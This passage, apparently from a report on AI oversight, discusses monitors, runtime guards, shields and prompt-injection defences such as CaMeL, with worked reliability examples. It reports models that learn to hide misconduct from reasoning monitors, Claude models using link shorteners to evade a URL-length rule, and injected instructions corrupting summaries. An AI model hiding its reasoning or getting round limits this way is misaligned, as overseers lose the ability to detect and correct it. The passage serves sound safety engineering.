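New users can change the false-alarm rate in the same way. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of conversations about computer security and 0.05% of all others, its overall rate is 0.1% when security makes up 1% of conversations. If security firms sign up and the share rises to 20%, the overall rate rises to 1%, and staff must handle ten times as many false alarms.

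New tasks and settings matter because a learned monitor, like the system it monitors, can fail on data unlike its training data. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues mention networks that look for polyps, small growths in the bowel. The networks found significantly fewer polyps when the hospital or lighting changed.

Retraining a model can change what a neuron's value means, so engineers have to rebuild the boxes around neuron values, and an activation probe may stop working. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on that reasoning being informative. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says its advanced models have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. If training penalises a model whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may also learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping. To avoid this, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training example.

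A monitor's accuracy also depends on the model it is built on. In OpenAI's tests, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than monitors built on two related models, Terra and Luna, partly because engineers had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol.

Developers can remeasure the false-alarm rate fairly easily, because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless. Remeasuring the detection rate is harder, because real violations are rare and the record includes only those that someone found. OpenAI therefore also uses simulated attacks and invented transcripts. By the 3/p rule, a monitor must catch 300 out of 300 planted violations before a developer can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of similar violations.

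Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend recalibrating monitors at set intervals and keeping logs so that engineers can study the failures the monitors missed. Mirto and colleagues argue that developers of AI agents must keep renewing their safety evidence after release, and note that European Union law already requires makers of medical devices to monitor their products after sale. But the release of a new model can immediately make recent measurements obsolete, so a fixed schedule is not enough for AI systems.

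## Can a simple verified guard make an unverified AI safe?

Most of the monitors in the previous section raise an alarm, but the harm may happen before anyone responds. A *guard* is a simple component that can override an untrusted one to keep the system within safe limits. Engineers can sometimes prove that a guard works even when they can prove nothing about the AI it controls. But a guard protects only against hazards it can measure, and only if there is a safe action to fall back on.

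### How the Simplex design works

The best-known design of this kind, Simplex, dates from the 1990s, and engineers now call the general approach *runtime assurance*. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, describe its three parts:

- The *advanced controller* does the job well, but nobody has verified it. In an AI system, this is usually a neural network.
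- The *safe controller* is a backup that may perform less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe.
- The *decision module* monitors the system and decides which controller is in charge.

The decision module has to switch while the backup can still recover. Let R be the set of recoverable states, meaning those from which the backup can keep the system safe. The rule is then:

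Leave the AI in control only if, whatever it does, the system will stay in R until the guard can next act.

If the system starts in R, this rule keeps it safe whatever action the AI takes. At each check, either the AI stays in control and the system remains in R until the next check, or the backup takes over from a state in R.

### The margin for the pump

Suppose a guard enforces the pump's volume limit of 50 ml. It reads the volume every 60 seconds and can close a separate shut-off valve, which takes 1 second. The hardware can deliver at most 100 ml per hour. In the worst case, the volume passes the guard's threshold just after a reading:

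1. Up to 60 seconds pass before the next reading.
2. The valve takes another second to close.
3. In those 61 seconds, the pump can deliver 100 × 61/3,600 ≈ 1.7 ml.

The guard must therefore trip, meaning close the valve, at 48.3 ml. For a limit L, a maximum flow q, a sampling period T and a closing time c, the threshold is

L − q(T + c).

The calculation uses the hardware's maximum of 100 ml per hour, although the limiter described earlier never requests more than 10. Using 10 would shrink the margin to 0.17 ml, but the guard would then depend on the limiter, so one fault could make both fail.

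A longer sampling period leaves less of the 50 ml for treatment:

| Sampling period | Possible flow before the valve closes | Guard must trip at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.06 ml | 49.9 ml |
| 60 seconds | 1.7 ml | 48.3 ml |
| 10 minutes | 16.7 ml | 33.3 ml |
| 30 minutes | 50.03 ml | No threshold works |

A guard that reads every ten minutes would end the treatment 3 hours and 20 minutes early for a patient who receives 5 ml per hour. It can avoid most of this lost time by reading more often near the limit. For example, it can read every 60 seconds up to 48.3 ml, then every second, and trip at 49.9 ml.

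The rate limit has no such margin. The volume can rise by only 1.7 ml in 61 seconds, but the network can change the requested rate from 5 to 100 ml per hour instantly. Even a guard that tripped at 6 ml per hour would act only after the breach. Enforcing the rate limit therefore requires a limiter that every request must pass through before reaching the motor.

### Conditions for an adequate sampling period

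The margin is harder to calculate for a car, whose safety depends on several speeds and distances. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) divides situations into four levels of risk: "safer", "safe", "unsafe" and "bad". The AI drives while the level is "safer", and the backup takes over when a reading shows "safe".

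They give three conditions for an adequate sampling period, from strictest to weakest:

- The level changes at most once between two readings.
- If two readings show different levels, the system passes through only those two in between. If they show the same level, it strays at most one level away.
- If neither reading is "unsafe" or "bad", the system was not "bad" in between.

Any one of these is enough if the system also meets two other requirements. It must not be able to skip the "safe" level between readings, because that level triggers the backup. From any "safe" state, the backup must also restore "safer" within a fixed number of readings without passing through "bad". Nigam and Talcott proved that such a system never becomes "bad", so engineers only have to analyse a single recovery.

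They used software to look for proofs with a sampling period of 0.1 seconds. For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at up to 10 metres per second, the software proved the weakest condition in all four versions of the problem, taking less than three minutes for each. For a car following another, the result depended on how hard the car in front might brake. If that car braked at no more than 2 metres per second squared, the software proved both that the sampling period was adequate and that the backup could recover.

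At 5 metres per second squared, the verification proved recovery only with a very aggressive backup controller, and after an hour it had not determined whether 0.1 seconds was short enough. It also did not determine this for an emergency stop, at 8 metres per second squared. The complete proof therefore covers ordinary braking but not sudden stops, when a driver most needs protection.

### Guards for aircraft, cars and learned controllers

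American F-16 fighter jets have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system since 2014. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares this path with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over, performs the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. To limit needless interventions, its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede the pilot" above preventing collisions.

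The US Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness in tight turns. This is strong evidence that such a guard can work, but calculating a detection rate would also require counting the times the system failed to act. The untrusted controller here is a person, though the same design could guard an AI pilot. The system cannot protect against obstacles missing from its map, such as a new tower.

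A NASA project applies the idea to a neural network that steers an uncrewed aircraft along the centreline of a runway, using a camera on the wing. He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, describe a monitor that reads the aircraft's signals once a second and checks rules such as these:

- The network may steer only between 9:00 and 14:30. Its developers had trained it on images from 9:00, and the aircraft's own shadow confuses it in the afternoon.
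- If the aircraft is too far to the right, it must not keep pointing further right for more than ten seconds.
- If dirt covers certain parts of the camera image, a second network takes over. This one performs worse overall but is less sensitive to dirt.
- The system must not switch back and forth too often.

If neither network is suitable, a conventional fallback takes over. The ten-second allowance reduces false alarms but requires a wider margin. An aircraft rolling at 5 metres per second and pointing 5 degrees to the right drifts 4.4 metres in ten seconds, so the rule's limit has to be at least that far from the runway's edge. He and Schumann tested the system in a flight simulator, but they do not report how often the rules catch failures or intervene needlessly.

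Yang and Wang (2025) report such rates in *Taming Silent Failures* for FAME, a framework that turns written safety requirements into monitors. They tested it on a network that detects pedestrians for a simulated car. The monitor required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of camera frames. A violation could trigger a controlled stop or a switch to a backup.

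In 100 simulated drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times without any sign of a problem. The monitor caught 29 of these failures, or 93.5%. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives. Because the numbers are small, the true detection rate could be from about 79% to 99%, and up to 3.6% of ordinary drives, or one in 28, could still produce a false alarm and a needless stop. The experiment measured only whether the monitor raised an alarm, not whether the car could then have stopped in time.

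In both missed cases, the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose an extra rule that no real pedestrian may receive such a label. A simulator can apply this rule because it has a record of which objects are pedestrians, but a car on the road would need a second source of information.

A *shield* restricts a learned controller's choice of actions without replacing the controller. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed shields for reinforcement learning. Software first calculates the recoverable states from a model of the surroundings. It starts with all allowed states and repeatedly removes any state in which every action could lead outside the remaining set, until there are none left to remove.

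For example, suppose a robot drives towards a wall and can change its speed by at most one square per step. A robot moving at speed 2 right next to the wall will crash, because even after braking it moves one more square. The software removes that state first. It then removes speed 3 at two squares from the wall, because even the hardest braking leads to the state just removed. During training and use, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a removed state. The guarantee therefore also covers training, when an unprotected system would make many of its mistakes. However, it holds only if the model of the surroundings is right.

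### Rules for language-model agents

A guard for a language-model agent usually sits between the model and its tools, like the limiter between the pump's network and motor. AgentSpec, the 2025 rule language from the previous section, checks each action before it runs and adds only milliseconds of delay. Its rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by programming agents and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. But the rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for self-driving cars prevented traffic violations in only five of eight scenarios.

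CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, protects agents against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a program that lists the steps. A second model reads the untrusted documents but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. A policy might forbid sending a confidential file to an address that came from an incoming email.

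With this protection, an agent completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, compared with 84% without it. The loss is fairly small for a guarantee that does not depend on the models recognising an attack. But the guarantee covers the agent's actions and not the truth of what it tells the user, so a planted instruction can still make the second model produce a false summary of a document.

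### Multiplying two kinds of evidence

A guard can also help justify a claim that a failure rate is too low to confirm by testing. Engineers cannot justify such a claim by multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary programs, because both may fail on the same inputs.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) showed that probabilities for the two channels can be multiplied if one channel is simple enough that it may be perfect. The idea came from work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor.

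The argument uses a different kind of probability for each channel:

- The complex channel, A, fails on a random demand with probability p. Testing can support a value of about 10⁻⁴.
- The simple channel, B, is *imperfect* with probability q, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Suppose that engineers put this at 10⁻³.

The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand:

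1. If B is perfect, the system never fails.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does.
3. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can be multiplied, which gives 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷.

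Overlapping failures are no obstacle here, because step 2 already assumes that they overlap completely.

A single program is either perfect or not, so Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, suggests defining the probability of imperfection, q, as the share of flawed programs among all those that comparable engineers might have written for the same task with the same methods. A program is also imperfect if its requirements are wrong, so a proof of correctness supports a low q but does not reduce it to zero.

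Littlewood and Rushby considered values of q between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but acknowledged that nobody had experience in assessing them. Direct evidence would be hard to collect, so for now q mostly reflects expert judgement. By the 3/p rule, it would take 3,000 comparable guards without a single flaw to support a value of 10⁻³ with 95% confidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail, and examining how many such systems had never failed in use.

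### Doubt that both estimates share

The multiplication is valid if p and q are known, but engineers only have estimates, and one mistake can make both of them wrong. For example, if the pump's designers have misunderstood how a drug affects children, the main controller and the guard may both allow a harmful dose. Littlewood and Rushby give such shared doubts a probability of their own, C, and assume that the system is certain to fail if they are justified:

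P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p × q.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C. This makes the limit about 100 times worse, raising it from 10⁻⁷ to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing q tenfold would hardly lower this limit, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from C.

Another method, credited to Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If engineers are 95% confident that p is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that q is below 10⁻³, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁷. This holds even if the two doubts are related.

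Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, argue that the estimates can be independent if missed deadlines are the only concern. Engineers measure how long the complex channel takes and calculate a safe upper limit for the simple one, so an error in one method need not affect the other. But this analysis assumes that the deadlines are right, so it leaves out an important source of doubt about both estimates.

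Against an attacker, nearly all the assurance comes from the guard. The value p applies to random demands, but someone who knows a weakness in A can trigger it every time, so p becomes 1. q stays the same because a perfect guard does not fail on any demand, whoever chooses it. The limit without shared doubts therefore rises to q, or 10⁻³.

### How guards fail

A guard cannot respond to a hazard that its measurements do not reveal. Torfah and colleagues tested this with another network that steers a simulated aircraft along a runway. They used 500 simulations to train a monitor that predicted the network's failures from the weather, the time of day and the starting position. The monitor learned to switch to the backup on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. But in many runs the aircraft still left the runway at a place where black skid marks covered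 the centreline, and the monitor had no data about skid marks. When the researchers trained a new monitor with this information, it switched to the backup there and the aircraft returned to the centre.

A guard can also fail when its measurements are accurate. In 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. Littlewood and Rushby explain that a monitor had received roll rates above 40 degrees per second, which its designers considered physically implausible. It therefore treated the readings as a sign of faulty electronics and caused a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor met its requirements, so proving that it did would not have prevented the incident.

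Attempts to avoid needless interventions can introduce new faults. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor measured the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier and seems unlikely to cause many false alarms.

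The fallback has to be safe too. Closing the pump's valve is safe only if the patient can manage without the drug until a nurse arrives. If the drug maintains the patient's blood pressure, a sudden stop could be fatal, so the guard might have to keep the pump running at a low rate. If that rate is 2 ml per hour and a nurse may take 30 minutes, the patient could receive another 1 ml, so the guard has to trip at 47.3 ml instead of 48.3 ml.

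Finally, the guard's model of its surroundings must be accurate. If someone squeezes the drug bag and raises the flow to 200 ml per hour, up to 3.4 ml can flow in 61 seconds. A guard that trips at 48.3 ml could then allow up to 51.7 ml, even though the proof of its margin contains no mistake.

### From a pump to an agent

These conditions are much easier to meet for a pump than for a general-purpose AI system:

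| | Infusion pump | Agent that writes code | Assistant that gives advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a guard can measure | Volume and flow rate | Commands, file changes, network connections and test results | The text of the conversation |
| Worst case before the guard acts | 1.7 ml of extra fluid | None, if the guard checks every command first | None, if the guard checks every answer first |
| Fallback | Close the valve and call a nurse | Block the command or restore a backup | Refuse, or refer the user to a person |
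| What a guard can miss | A limit that is wrong for this patient | A subtle flaw in code that passes its tests | Plausible advice that is wrong for this user |

A snapshot guard gets no useful warning before a programming agent does harm, because a single command can delete a database or publish a password. The guard has to check each command before it runs. Some restrictions are simple enough to enforce reliably, such as cutting off the network or denying access to files outside one folder. Rules that describe particular actions are easier to get around, as when Claude models used link-shortening services to avoid a limit on the length of web addresses. Code the agent writes may also cause harm if someone installs it where the guard doesn't operate.

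Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that correct output from general-purpose agents is hard to specify and check. But conventional software can check some solutions that only AI can find, as Lean's kernel does with proofs.

Advice is the hardest case, partly because refusing to answer is not always safe. Someone who has taken too many tablets and asks whether to go to hospital may be harmed if the assistant refuses to answer. A guard could send every such question to a doctor, but it would first have to recognise the question, which requires a language model or something similar.

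### Guard the AI or make it trustworthy?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the general case for guards in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Engineers traditionally need a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI. They therefore want to rely on the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, some of which engineers can verify. In their 2025 paper, they go further, calling the alignment of opaque AI models an intractable problem and urging engineers to design systems that use AI safely instead of trying to make the AI itself safe.

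They also acknowledge the serious difficulty that many guards need AI to perceive their surroundings. A self-driving car's guard must detect other vehicles, and conventional software does this poorly. There is little reason to believe that a guard containing a neural network is perfect, so engineers can no longer multiply p by q and must again allow for both channels failing on the same inputs. Using different sensors and differently trained networks makes shared failures less likely, but engineers can't assume it eliminates them.

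The opposing view is that developers should put most of their effort into making the AI itself trustworthy. A rule covers only the harms its author foresaw, whereas a well-trained model may recognise a harmful request that no rule describes. A guard around an unreliable AI also intervenes often, and people tend to switch off a guard that keeps interrupting them. A more capable AI is also more likely to find a harmful action that the rules permit.

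The disagreement depends largely on whether engineers can define the harm by something they can measure. For the pump they can, and a few lines of verified code offer better protection than any amount of training. For medical advice from a chatbot, no simple guard could be called perfect, so safety depends mainly on how well the model behaves. A coding agent falls in between, because a guard can limit which files it changes but not ensure that its code is sound.
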